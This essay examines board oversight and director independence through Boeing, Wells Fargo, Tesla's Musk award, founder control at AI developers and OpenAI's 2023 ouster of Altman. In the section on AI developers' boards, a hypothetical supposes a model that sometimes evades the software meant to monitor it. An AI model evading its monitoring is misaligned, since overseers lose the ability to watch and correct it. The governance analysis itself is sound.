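The shareholders now listed 95 pages of reports to the board about inexperienced workers, faulty parts from a supplier, debris left in aircraft and poor record-keeping, and argued that almost every one was a red flag. Zurn replied that treating them this way would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. A red flag has to warn of a violation of law or a serious harm to the company, and it has to resemble what later went wrong.

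Zurn also distinguished legal risk from business risk. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, but they have wide discretion over business decisions such as how many aircraft to build each month. The shareholders cited Massey, a coal company whose chief executive had knowingly flouted mine safety laws. Zurn found nothing similar at Boeing, which had sometimes delayed production increases when it found defects.

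### Better oversight or more paperwork

The size of the claims that now survive dismissal is one argument that the duty has become real. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes an $8 billion case against Meta's directors and officers that went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first such trial involving a director of a public company. The parties settled on the second day of trial. Boeing's board also behaved differently after 2021. Its safety committee met within a day of the 2024 accident and planned for some members to join a factory inspection, which took place less than two weeks later. That is a large change from an optional call after twenty-five days, but 346 deaths and a criminal case would have made any board more attentive, even without the suit.

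One reason to think the duty mostly produces paperwork is that courts rely on documents to judge a board. In 2021 the court was willing to infer that evidence in the directors' favour did not exist if the documents contained none. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) notes that the case depended on what the board had not done "or at least did not document doing". Lawyers will naturally advise boards to document more. Delaware strengthened that incentive in 2025, when it limited shareholders' inspections mainly to formal records such as minutes and board papers.

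The 2026 ruling shows that a board can leave important questions unasked and still meet the legal standard. In 2022 and 2023, management told directors that workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. In the second report, management said that a year of training and new tools had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn viewed this as a risk that management was addressing. A more demanding board might have asked why the training and tools had not helped more.

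The same reports mentioned letters and formal actions from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The shareholders believed that some of these concerned the records workers must keep when they remove parts, the kind of records that were missing for the four bolts. But the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what the letters were about, so the letters did not count as red flags. A director who asks about such a letter and then does nothing therefore faces more legal risk than one who never asks.

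After the accident, the FAA found 97 alleged cases in which Boeing had not complied with its rules. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the new committee, so the number does not prove that the committee was useless. The duty seems to have made Boeing's board receive and discuss safety information, which it had hardly done before, but it did not make the board use that information well. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) concludes that bad faith remains difficult to plead even after highly publicized events.

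### How much a part-time board can take in

Some researchers doubt that boards can use such information well. Boivie, Bednar, Aguilera and colleagues (2016), in *Are boards designed to fail?*, reviewed almost 300 research articles on monitoring. They treat a board as a group that must obtain, process and share information, and ask what prevents it from doing so. Three of the reviewers summarise ten barriers in FM magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* (2016).

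Three barriers affect individual directors, who may have demanding jobs, come from very different businesses or sit on several other boards. Five arise within the board. It may be too large or meet too rarely, its members may defer to the chief executive, and a powerful chief executive may control the agenda and the flow of information. The fifth is diversity, which gives a board more knowledge but can make members slower to share their doubts. The last two barriers are the company's size and complexity. General Electric had more than 300,000 employees in 2015, in businesses from health care to aviation, and its part-time directors attended 13 board meetings that year.

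Boivie and colleagues conclude that boards are poorly suited to continuous monitoring, but expect boards to do better as advisers and in short periods of intense work, such as replacing a chief executive or judging an acquisition. They also suggest bringing more insiders back onto boards.

Several of these barriers were present at Boeing, which was huge and complex and whose chief executive was also chairman, but they don't fully explain what happened. Lack of time can explain why directors failed to spot a flaw in flight software, but not why they had no safety committee or waited twenty-five days to discuss a crash. Boivie and colleagues think boards are best at short bursts of work in response to events like the Indonesian crash, yet Boeing's board did not respond that way. Their review is more convincing about the limits of boards that try to oversee management than about boards that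 have not started to.

### Misleading figures at Wells Fargo

The board of the bank Wells Fargo did receive information, but it was misleading. Branch employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers had not authorised. In May 2015 the board's risk committee heard that the bank had dismissed 230 people over such practices. The directors did not learn that the total was about 5,300 until September 2016, when the bank settled with regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney.

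Wells Fargo's independent directors published their findings in the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). They blamed Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch bank, and her risk officer for keeping the number of dismissals from the board. John Stumpf, the chief executive, had believed that a few bad employees were responsible. A figure of 230 dismissals, in a company with more than 260,000 employees, would have seemed to confirm his view.

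The decline in the share of new accounts that customers put money into would have been harder to explain away. It fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to less than 80 percent in 2012, which suggests that the bank was selling more accounts that people did not want. According to the report, nobody had identified sales practices to the board as a noteworthy risk until 2014, although a newspaper had exposed the problem in Los Angeles in late 2013.

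The directors had a conflict of interest because they were investigating a failure that was partly their own. According to a California State Assembly document, every director except the bank's president counted as independent, and one of the four who led the inquiry also chaired the board's risk committee. In *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (2017), the governance adviser Eleanor Bloxham complained that the report largely ignored the board's central role. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reports that Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors how to vote, recommended voting against 12 of the 15 directors, but shareholders re-elected all of them.

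The report's finding that managers hid the number is still credible, because the board embarrassed itself by admitting that it had learned a basic fact about its own bank from a public settlement. But the finding also lets the directors avoid explaining why they had not asked how many people the bank had dismissed in total.

### What the duty would ask of an AI developer's board

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Lawyers have therefore had to reason from cases in other industries, such as ice cream and aircraft manufacturing.

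The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that the oversight duty applies to directors personally as soon as their company deploys AI. That view is hard to reconcile with the Boeing ruling issued two months later. If a retailer buys an AI system that forecasts demand badly, it has made a poor business decision, which the oversight duty rarely covers.

The argument is stronger for a company whose main product is AI. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, finds no clear standard for what is mission critical. It suggests that courts may treat legal risks as mission critical when they are central to a company with a single line of business and breaking the rules could stop it from operating. A developer that sells only AI models resembles Blue Bell in this respect.

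An AI developer's board would need more than a capable safety team. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* warns that a patchwork of oversight at the operating level is not enough. Blue Bell's manuals and plant inspections fell short for the same reason. To follow *Marchand*, the board would make one of its committees responsible for model safety, discuss it on a fixed schedule, and decide in advance which test results and incidents management must report. It would also have to respond to serious incidents, which Boeing's board did not do after the first crash.

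A board could meet this duty and still make the wrong decision. Suppose tests show that a new model sometimes evades the software meant to monitor it. Management proposes adding safeguards and releasing the model in three weeks, and the directors discuss the plan and approve it. If the model later causes serious harm, the directors would probably not be liable, because they considered the risk in good faith. They could be liable if a law required another test before release and they knowingly let the company skip it.

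Much therefore depends on what the law requires of developers. Akin Gump describes AI regulation as fragmented, which leaves directors without a clear minimum to meet. California has supplied part of that minimum by requiring the largest developers, since January 2026, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A developer that ignores its framework may now be breaking the law, so a report to the board that it is ignoring the framework looks much more like a red flag than it did when the framework was voluntary.

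AI also complicates the reporting system. Pierluigi Matera observes in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that public companies increasingly use AI to monitor compliance and detect anomalies. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) adds that they also use it to filter internal complaints. If such a system wrongly discards one serious complaint in twenty, the directors may see a regular, reassuring report with no sign of what is missing. They would have to ask how often anyone checks the discarded complaints, especially at a developer that uses its own models to watch for misconduct by those models.

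Even a successful suit would compensate only the company. If an AI system caused $1 billion of harm to the public and cost its developer $50 million in fines and settlements, shareholders could seek to recover the $50 million for the developer, but the people harmed would need to bring a separate claim.

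## Tesla: independent directors under a controlling founder

Directors can have all the information they need and still not oppose the chief executive. In January 2018, six Tesla directors unanimously approved a pay award worth up to $55.8 billion for Elon Musk, the company's chief executive and chairman. They knew the terms, and Tesla told shareholders that all six were independent.

Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued. After a trial in *Tornetta v. Musk*, Kathaleen McCormick (2024), the head of the Delaware Court of Chancery, ruled that Musk had controlled the board's decision. She cancelled the award. The Delaware Supreme Court restored it in December 2025 without deciding whether she had been right about the board.

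### What the award was for

The award came in twelve parts, each an option to buy 1 percent of Tesla's shares at the January 2018 price. To earn all twelve, Musk had to raise Tesla's market value from about $50 billion to $650 billion, in steps of $50 billion, and meet a target for revenue or profit at each step. The award was about 250 times as large as the median award at comparable companies and more than 33 times as large as the closest comparison, Musk's own 2012 award.

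The directors' lawyers summed up the bargain as "6% for $600 billion", because Musk's stake would rise from 21.9 percent to at most 28.3 percent. The $55.8 billion award was about 9 percent of $600 billion. But Musk already had a strong reason to make Tesla grow. Even without the award, $600 billion of growth would have added about $131 billion to the value of his existing 21.9 percent stake. He had also told investors in May 2017 that he meant to stay involved with Tesla for the rest of his life.

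In an August 2017 presentation, a consultant asked whether Musk needed more pay at all, given his stake. McCormick found no evidence that any director discussed the question. The directors' best answer would have been that Musk also ran the rocket company SpaceX and might have moved his attention there. Yet they never asked him to commit any amount of time to Tesla. A time commitment was on the agenda for a call with him in September, but nobody raised it. Musk testified that the idea was "silly", and Tesla's general counsel said that asking would have been "like saying goodbye to Elon".

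It is less clear how hard the targets were. Tesla's valuation expert estimated that Musk had a 46 percent chance of reaching the first market-value target and less than a 10 percent chance of reaching each one from the sixth onwards. But Tesla forecast internally that it would meet eleven of the sixteen revenue and profit targets by 2020. Those forecasts were meant to motivate staff, and Tesla often missed them. Musk had reached every market-value target by mid-2022.

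### The directors' ties to Musk

Musk and his brother Kimbal, also a director, did not vote, and a third director was on leave. The other six approved the award.

| Director | Ties to Musk | McCormick's view |
|---|---|---|
| Antonio Gracias | Stakes worth over $1 billion in Musk's companies, family holidays together, and a $1 million personal loan to Musk | Not independent |
| Ira Ehrenpreis, chair of the pay committee | Friend for over 15 years, with at least $75 million in Musk's other companies | Acted as if beholden to Musk |
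| Robyn Denholm | No friendship, but about $17 million in Tesla board pay from 2014 to 2017 | Acted as if beholden to Musk |
| Brad Buss | No friendship, but about 44 percent of his wealth came from Musk's companies | Acted as if beholden to Musk |
| James Murdoch | Friend who joined the board after a family holiday with Musk | Not independent |
| Linda Johnson Rice | None that mattered, as Tornetta conceded | Followed the others |

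The stock exchange's pay limits exclude board fees, so Denholm's pay as a Tesla director could not have disqualified her as independent. She earned about $3 million a year from her other job. Her Tesla options later brought her $280 million, which she called "life-changing", but most of that gain came after the 2018 vote and is weak evidence of what influenced her at the time.

Ties alone don't explain the result, because Johnson Rice had none and voted the same way. McCormick's second explanation is that Musk was what some legal scholars call a "superstar CEO", one whom directors and investors believe to be irreplaceable. Directors who believe this may defer to the CEO out of concern for the company. As in Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a chief executive who is hard to replace has more bargaining power. Tesla had not identified a successor to Musk before 2021.

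The deference went beyond pay. After Musk settled fraud charges over a tweet in 2018, Tesla agreed to have a committee of independent directors oversee his public statements. Denholm, by then the chair, said at trial that she was unsure whether the committee was doing its job. She knew that Musk sent some tweets to a lawyer, waited as long as he chose, and posted them if he heard nothing.

### How the board negotiated

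In April 2017 Ehrenpreis called Musk about a new award, and Musk proposed one with fifteen parts. His proposal remained the working plan until he changed it himself seven months later. Todd Maron, Tesla's general counsel and formerly Musk's divorce lawyer, ran the process and carried messages between Musk and the directors. Ehrenpreis and Gracias joined the group that worked out the details, while attendance was optional for Denholm and Buss, the committee members with fewer ties to Musk. The committee first saw terms in July, in a presentation that listed smaller alternatives but put a value only on Musk's version.

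In November Musk offered to take less, but as he worded it, the offer came to 29 million shares, more than the 25 million he had first proposed. When Maron sent him the figures, Musk cut his request to 21 million. At trial he described this as "me negotiating against myself".

The directors' lawyers presented several terms as concessions the board had won. One was the final structure of twelve parts, which required $100 billion more growth than the ten parts Musk had last proposed. McCormick found that the number of parts had changed because the board preferred a simpler way of counting shares. Another was a requirement that Musk hold his shares for five years. The only explanation for this requirement in the records was that Ehrenpreis had wanted "creative options" for lowering the value Tesla would have to report to the public.

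Tesla pointed to nine months of work and ten meetings, but Musk set the timetable or changed his terms shortly before six of those meetings. The committee's consultant did not make the usual comparison with other chief executives' pay because he thought the award was too far from the market for the comparison to be useful. Ehrenpreis testified about the talks with Musk, "We were not on different sides of things."

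The directors never found out whether Musk would have accepted 8 percent instead of 12. He might have refused any change, so nobody can know what tougher bargaining would have achieved.

### Why the judge did not defer to the board

Courts normally apply the lenient business judgment rule to executive pay. When a company makes a deal with its controlling shareholder, however, Delaware judges by default apply a much stricter test called entire fairness, under which the defendants must prove that both the process and the price were fair. McCormick therefore had to decide whether someone with 21.9 percent of the votes could be a controller.

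The judge decided that Musk could be a controlling shareholder, at least for this transaction. An opponent would have needed about 71 percent of the other shareholders' votes to defeat him. He was also founder, chairman and chief executive, he hired and fired senior managers, and he had close ties to the people who were supposed to bargain with him.

The defendants could have shifted the burden of proof to Tornetta if fully informed shareholders had approved the award. Holders of 73 percent of the voted shares, not counting the Musk brothers', did approve it in March 2018. But Tesla had told them in the proxy statement that the committee was independent and had not mentioned Gracias's friendship with Musk. It also left out the April telephone call, which at least four drafts had described. The voting adviser Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) opposed the award because of its size. An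 internal email shows that ISS went no further because it would have had to say the board was too weak to stand up to Musk.

### The second vote and the appeal

Tesla asked its shareholders to vote on the plan again in June 2024, after sending them McCormick's 200-page opinion. Holders of 72 percent of the disinterested shares voted in favour. McCormick gave the vote no effect, partly because it came after the trial. Tesla (2025) argued in its appeal that she had overruled shareholders in the name of protecting them. They had gained about $600 billion under the plan, and Musk would have received nothing if he had failed to double the company's value.

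Tesla also said a similar award at 2024 share prices could result in an accounting charge of more than $25 billion, compared with the $2.3 billion it had already recorded. A special committee met 16 times before recommending the vote, although it had only one member after the other resigned.

The second vote is good evidence that investors wanted to keep the award, but weaker evidence that the directors had done their job in 2018, when they had to decide how much Tesla needed to promise Musk for future work. By 2024 he had done the work, and rejecting the award could have driven him away. Vanguard, a large shareholder that had opposed the award in 2018, changed its vote because it could judge the plan in hindsight.

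The Supreme Court's ruling was narrow, as the table shows.

| Question | McCormick | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| Did Musk control the decision? | Yes | Not decided |
| Did the directors breach their duties? | Yes | Not decided |
| Did the 2024 vote cure the problem? | No | Not decided |
| Should Musk lose the award? | Yes | No; Tornetta won $1 for Tesla |
| Fees for Tornetta's lawyers | $345 million | About $54.5 million |

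Cancelling a contract is meant to put both sides back where they started. The justices thought this was impossible, because Musk had worked for six years and would have received nothing for it. They also held that his older shares could not count as payment for this work, as Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s Tesla Compensation* (2025) explains. The law firm concludes that McCormick's findings against the directors still stand. Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Pay Package* emphasises that the justices had "varying views" on those findings, so another court may not follow them. (Wilson Sonsini had advised the pay committee on the award.)

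### How common hidden ties are

Tesla was an extreme case, but friendships and shared backgrounds are common on boards. *It pays to have friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) examined the hundred largest American companies for social ties between chief executives and directors, such as having attended the same university, served in the same branch of the military, or come from the same region. By the conventional test, 87 percent of the boards were independent, but the figure fell to 62 percent when social ties were also counted. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less and tied pay and dismissal more closely to results.

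The measure is crude, since two people who attended the same university may never have met. Causation is also uncertain, because a powerful chief executive can both demand higher pay and fill the board with people from his own circle. In a larger sample of about 1,500 companies, Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking*, confirmed that more powerful chief executives tended to get more directors with ties to them. To separate cause from effect, they examined board changes after directors' deaths and retirements, which are less likely to reflect the chief executive's wishes. Companies were worth less when directors had ties to the chief executive, especially if little else constrained management, and companies with more such ties made worse acquisitions.

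*Does the Rolodex Matter?*, a study of French companies, found that chief executives who shared social networks with directors were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results, even after allowing for the chief executives' ability. When they did lose their jobs, they were also more likely to find better ones than other chief executives who lost theirs.

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) used the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, called co-opted directors, as a proxy for directors' gratitude to the chief executive. The sample covered roughly 1,500 large, medium-sized and small listed companies from 1996 to 2010, and CFA Institute (2015) reports that co-opted directors held on average 47 percent of the seats. As this share rose, chief executives' dismissals depended less on performance, and their pay increased without becoming more closely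 tied to results. The share of directors who were both independent and not co-opted predicted a board's monitoring better than the share who were independent.

At Tesla, this measure would have misidentified the directors closest to Musk. Gracias and Ehrenpreis had the strongest ties to him among the committee's members, but they joined the board in 2007, before he became chief executive in October 2008, so neither counts as co-opted. Johnson Rice counts because she joined later, although she had no ties to him. The measure works on average because most chief executives have little say over a board before they take the job, but Musk had chaired Tesla's board since 2004.

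*The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-opted directors to more innovation and suggests that managers take more risks on research when they are less afraid of dismissal. The study also found that pay and dismissal depended less on performance where there were more co-opted independent directors, which is consistent with Coles and colleagues' account of how these directors behave. The two accounts differ on whether weaker monitoring can be worthwhile, which probably depends on what kind of risk the chief executive wants to take.

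As Governance Intelligence describes, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2012) studied stock analysts who became directors of companies they had once covered. The analysts' recommendations showed their opinions before they joined the boards. Of these recommendations, 82 percent had been to buy the shares, compared with 57 percent for other analysts. The appointed analysts had also been less accurate than their peers, which suggests that companies did not choose them simply for their understanding of the business. Few directors are former analysts, so the result may not apply to others, but it does show that a company can find a sympathetic director who has no disqualifying tie to it.

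### Directors who answer to the controller

In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani argue that the main problem in a controlled company comes from the controller's power to decide who joins the board and who stays. A director who blocks a deal the controller wants can expect to lose the seat, while one who approves a bad deal risks little, because the outside investors who lose money on it cannot vote anyone out. Directors would face these incentives even if they had no social or financial ties to the controller, so better definitions of independence don't remove them.

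They propose making some directors answerable to the public investors, meaning all the shareholders except the controller. These investors could choose the directors, veto candidates, or decide whether directors stay. The directors would need only a minority of seats, because they would mainly review decisions in which the controller has a conflict of interest. The controller would still run the business. Italy already reserves at least one seat on a listed company's board for a candidate that minority shareholders propose.

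One objection is that such directors could divide the board or serve investors who want quick profits. Another is that outside shareholders may admire the controller as much as the board does. Tesla's outside shareholders approved Musk's award twice, so directors answerable to them might have approved it too. But those directors would have risked less by asking for better terms first.

### Delaware's 2025 law

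Delaware moved in the opposite direction. McCormick's ruling was one of several that angered controlling shareholders, and Musk's companies left the state for Texas and Nevada. In March 2025 Delaware enacted a law known as SB 21, which made three important changes:

- A director of a listed company is presumed disinterested if the board finds that he or she passes the stock exchange's independence test with respect to the company and any controller involved. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts".
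- A shareholder with less than half the votes counts as a controller only with at least a third of them and managerial power to match, or with the right to choose most of the board.
- For most deals with a controller, approval by either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the disinterested shareholders' votes is enough to protect the deal. To take a company private, a controller needs both.

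If a deal qualifies under SB21, a court can neither block it nor award damages, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026). Musk, with 21.9 percent of Tesla's votes, would not have been a controller under SB21's definition. Gracias would have had a presumption in his favour, although his holidays with Musk and his billion-dollar stake would probably have overcome it.

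Potter Anderson, the firm that defended the law for the state, says business groups and state officials backed it to make the rules predictable and keep companies in Delaware, which earns substantial fees from them. Sherman and Neely (2025) note in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk’s 2018 Equity Award* that the ruling against Musk had helped drive the movement of companies out of the state. Opponents called the law unconstitutional and contrary to Delaware's legal tradition, as Neff, Gerber and colleagues report in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*.

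Shareholders now need detailed facts about a director's relationships before they can question anyone under oath, which is difficult in practice. Tornetta's lawyers obtained much of the evidence against Tesla's board, in emails, drafts and testimony, only after the case had begun. The same law also limited what shareholders can inspect before suing. A presumption based on the stock exchange's test will be right about most directors, but the test leaves out the friendships and gratitude that the research found to matter.

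In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. The shareholder who brought the case argued that the law unconstitutionally took away the Court of Chancery's power to do justice in individual cases and wiped out existing claims. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21* reports that the justices rejected both arguments. They decided only that the legislature had the power to pass the law, so whether it protects investors well enough remains disputed.

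### AI developers with controlling founders

Several developers of advanced AI belong to companies whose founders have far more power over the board than Musk had at Tesla. They usually get it from dual-class shares, which give some shareholders more votes per share than others. If a founder owns 13 percent of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one, the founder casts 130 of every 217 votes, or 60 percent. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. (Anthropic's planned listing includes a special share that gives its founders 50.1 percent of most votes.)

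Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that since 1980, technology companies with dual-class shares have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can most easily persuade investors to accept fewer votes, so the difference does not show that founder control caused the higher returns.

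Meta's numbers are close to those in the example. Its 2025 proxy statement gave Mark Zuckerberg, the chairman and chief executive, about 61 percent of the votes. Most of the other directors are formally independent, although Meta could use the exemption for controlled companies. In 2016 three of them formed a committee to negotiate with Zuckerberg over a new class of shares that would let him give away most of his stock and keep control. Court papers later showed that one of the three, the investor Marc Andreessen, had texted Zuckerberg during the talks to tell him what worried the others and how to respond. The committee approved the plan. Meta, then called Facebook, dropped it in 2017, days before a shareholder suit was due to go to trial. Zuckerberg said the rise in the share price had made it unnecessary. Andreessen was still a director in 2025.

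At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half the votes in 2025, but neither had a majority alone. The board could therefore dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, if it persuaded one of the two founders. Seven of the ten directors counted as independent, including John Doerr and Ram Shriram, who had both invested in Google in the 1990s.

SpaceXAI is part of SpaceX, which bought Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026. Musk controlled both companies, so he was on both sides of the deal. SpaceX told American regulators in 2016 that a trust of his held 54 percent of its shares and 78 percent of its votes, though the figures have changed because SpaceX has since issued many new shares. Gracias was also a director of SpaceX when he approved Musk's award at Tesla. SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, and Texas now lets listed companies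 bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than 3 percent of the shares, a stake that would be worth $30 billion in a $1 trillion company.

Independent directors in a founder-controlled company have the most power when the founder wants something for himself. Suppose the founder of a listed Delaware company wants it to buy his private AI start-up for $5 billion. If the directors on the reviewing committee refuse, he needs the outside shareholders' approval or must be ready to prove in court that the price is fair. Either would be slow and embarrassing, so a committee willing to refuse can often get a lower price.

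Suppose the same founder wants to release a model that the company's safety staff consider dangerous. He gains from the release in the same way as every other shareholder, so he doesn't need the special approval required for conflicted deals. The directors could vote to delay the release or dismiss him as chief executive. But McCormick points out that a majority shareholder of a Delaware company can remove directors and fill the vacancies by written consent, without waiting for a meeting, unless the charter prevents it. A new board could reverse the decision within days.

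A director who expects this can still resign. American securities rules require a listed company to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement with it, and to publish any letter the director writes about the reasons. The disclosure could alert regulators, customers and employees before the model is released. Bebchuk and Hamdani's remedy, making directors answerable to public investors, would help less here. Such directors could resist a founder who overcharged the company for his start-up, but if the dangerous model looked profitable, investors might want them to vote for its release.

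## OpenAI in 2023: a board that dismissed the chief executive and could not make it last

In 2023 no shareholder could remove the directors of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, because a nonprofit controlled the company. On November 17 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

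### A charity in control of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity funded by donations. Developing advanced AI soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to employees. The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole group.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) explains that OpenAI's directors answered to almost nobody. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its purpose, which at OpenAI was to develop AI that benefits humanity. Usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue them for neglecting that purpose. The main subsidiary's partnership agreement put the purpose ahead of profit. OpenAI advised investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation" and capped their profits at up to 100 times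 the amount invested.

In January 2023 Microsoft's president sent the company's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion in OpenAI, according to GeekWire. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no vote on its members.

By November 2023 the board had six members.

| Director | Main job | Relevant ties | Part in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Employee and co-founder | Dismissed |
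| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of the board | Employee and co-founder | Lost his seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Employee and co-founder, with a stake in the company | In favour |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Quora's app Poe sold access to chatbots from OpenAI and its rivals | In favour |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | None with OpenAI beyond the board, which she joined in 2018 | In favour |
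| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Had worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder whose co-founder is married to the president of Anthropic, a rival | In favour |

The last three were the independent directors, and they held no stake in OpenAI. Stock exchange rules would have required a listed company to have a fourth. The investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd and Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Elon Musk's companies, had left the board earlier in the year, and nobody had replaced them. Hoffman was also a director of Microsoft, so the board lost a member who knew OpenAI's largest investor well.

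The vacancies on the board made the dismissal possible. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had thought Altman should go for at least a year before the dismissal (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

### Five days in November

That autumn Sutskever told the independent directors that Altman lied and set executives against one another. One of them, probably D'Angelo, asked for evidence. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo, mostly from screenshots that the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had given him, and sent it as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions.

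On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). OpenAI (2023) said publicly the next day that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Brockman was supposed to stay on as president, but he quit within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left the same day, including the director of research.

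Over the weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that letting that happen would be inconsistent with the company's mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. The directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea, and it was soon dropped because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

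On Sunday the board called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission". That night it replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Murati texted Altman that things looked "directionally very bad". Altman asked why the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him to return. His account is hard to reconcile with their public statement.

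Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had begun preparing to absorb OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, now offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and then to everyone else at OpenAI. On Monday employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. More than 750 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati, whose name came first, and Sutskever.

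Many employees had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at at least $80 billion, up from $29 billion at the previous sale. After the dismissal, some investors started to pull out and considered valuing the shares at zero. The sale went through in February 2024, after Altman had returned as chief executive.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the former treasury secretary Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, though they had the legal right to stay. In exchange, Altman and Brockman agreed to stay off the board for the time being, and Altman accepted an investigation.

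### Competing accounts of the reasons

Toner and McCauley explained the dismissal in recorded testimony for *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in spring 2026. Toner attributed it to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

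Some of the directors' complaints were specific. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. The directors also alleged that Altman had misled them about safety procedures and had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund.

The law firm WilmerHale finished its review in March 2024, after conducting dozens of interviews and examining more than 30,000 documents, according to a summary by OpenAI. The firm found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A loss of trust led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported. The review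 also criticised the directors for not realising that the dismissal would destabilise the company and for giving Altman no chance to respond, according to Gerut's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024).

These findings only partly clear Altman, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct does not require it. The review's conclusions about safety also conflict less with the former directors' account than they appear to. Directors who think a chief executive gives them unreliable information about safety tests cannot know whether the next product is safe, even if they have no complaint about any particular product. McCauley said she had worried about the board's oversight because the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.

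The review's conclusions are difficult to check because OpenAI published only a summary (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024), whereas Enron and Wells Fargo published their boards' reports. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that he should not have returned would have called their appointments into question. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

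The trial added evidence on both sides. Murati testified that Altman had told people opposite things and had sometimes deceived her, but she described her concerns as "completely management related". Sutskever confirmed that he had written of a "consistent pattern of lying", but admitted that he had relied on Murati for much of the memo without checking it. His claim that Altman had lost an earlier job for similar behaviour was thirdhand. He had not spoken to most of the people he suggested the directors might question, because "it didn't occur to me", and did not know whether anyone else had.

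Altman denied being dishonest. The Mendocino Voice reported that when Musk's lawyer named four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them, Altman said he disagreed. Most of the people involved have interests of their own. Sutskever and Murati now run competing AI companies, but Sutskever still has a stake in OpenAI, which gives him a reason not to damage it.

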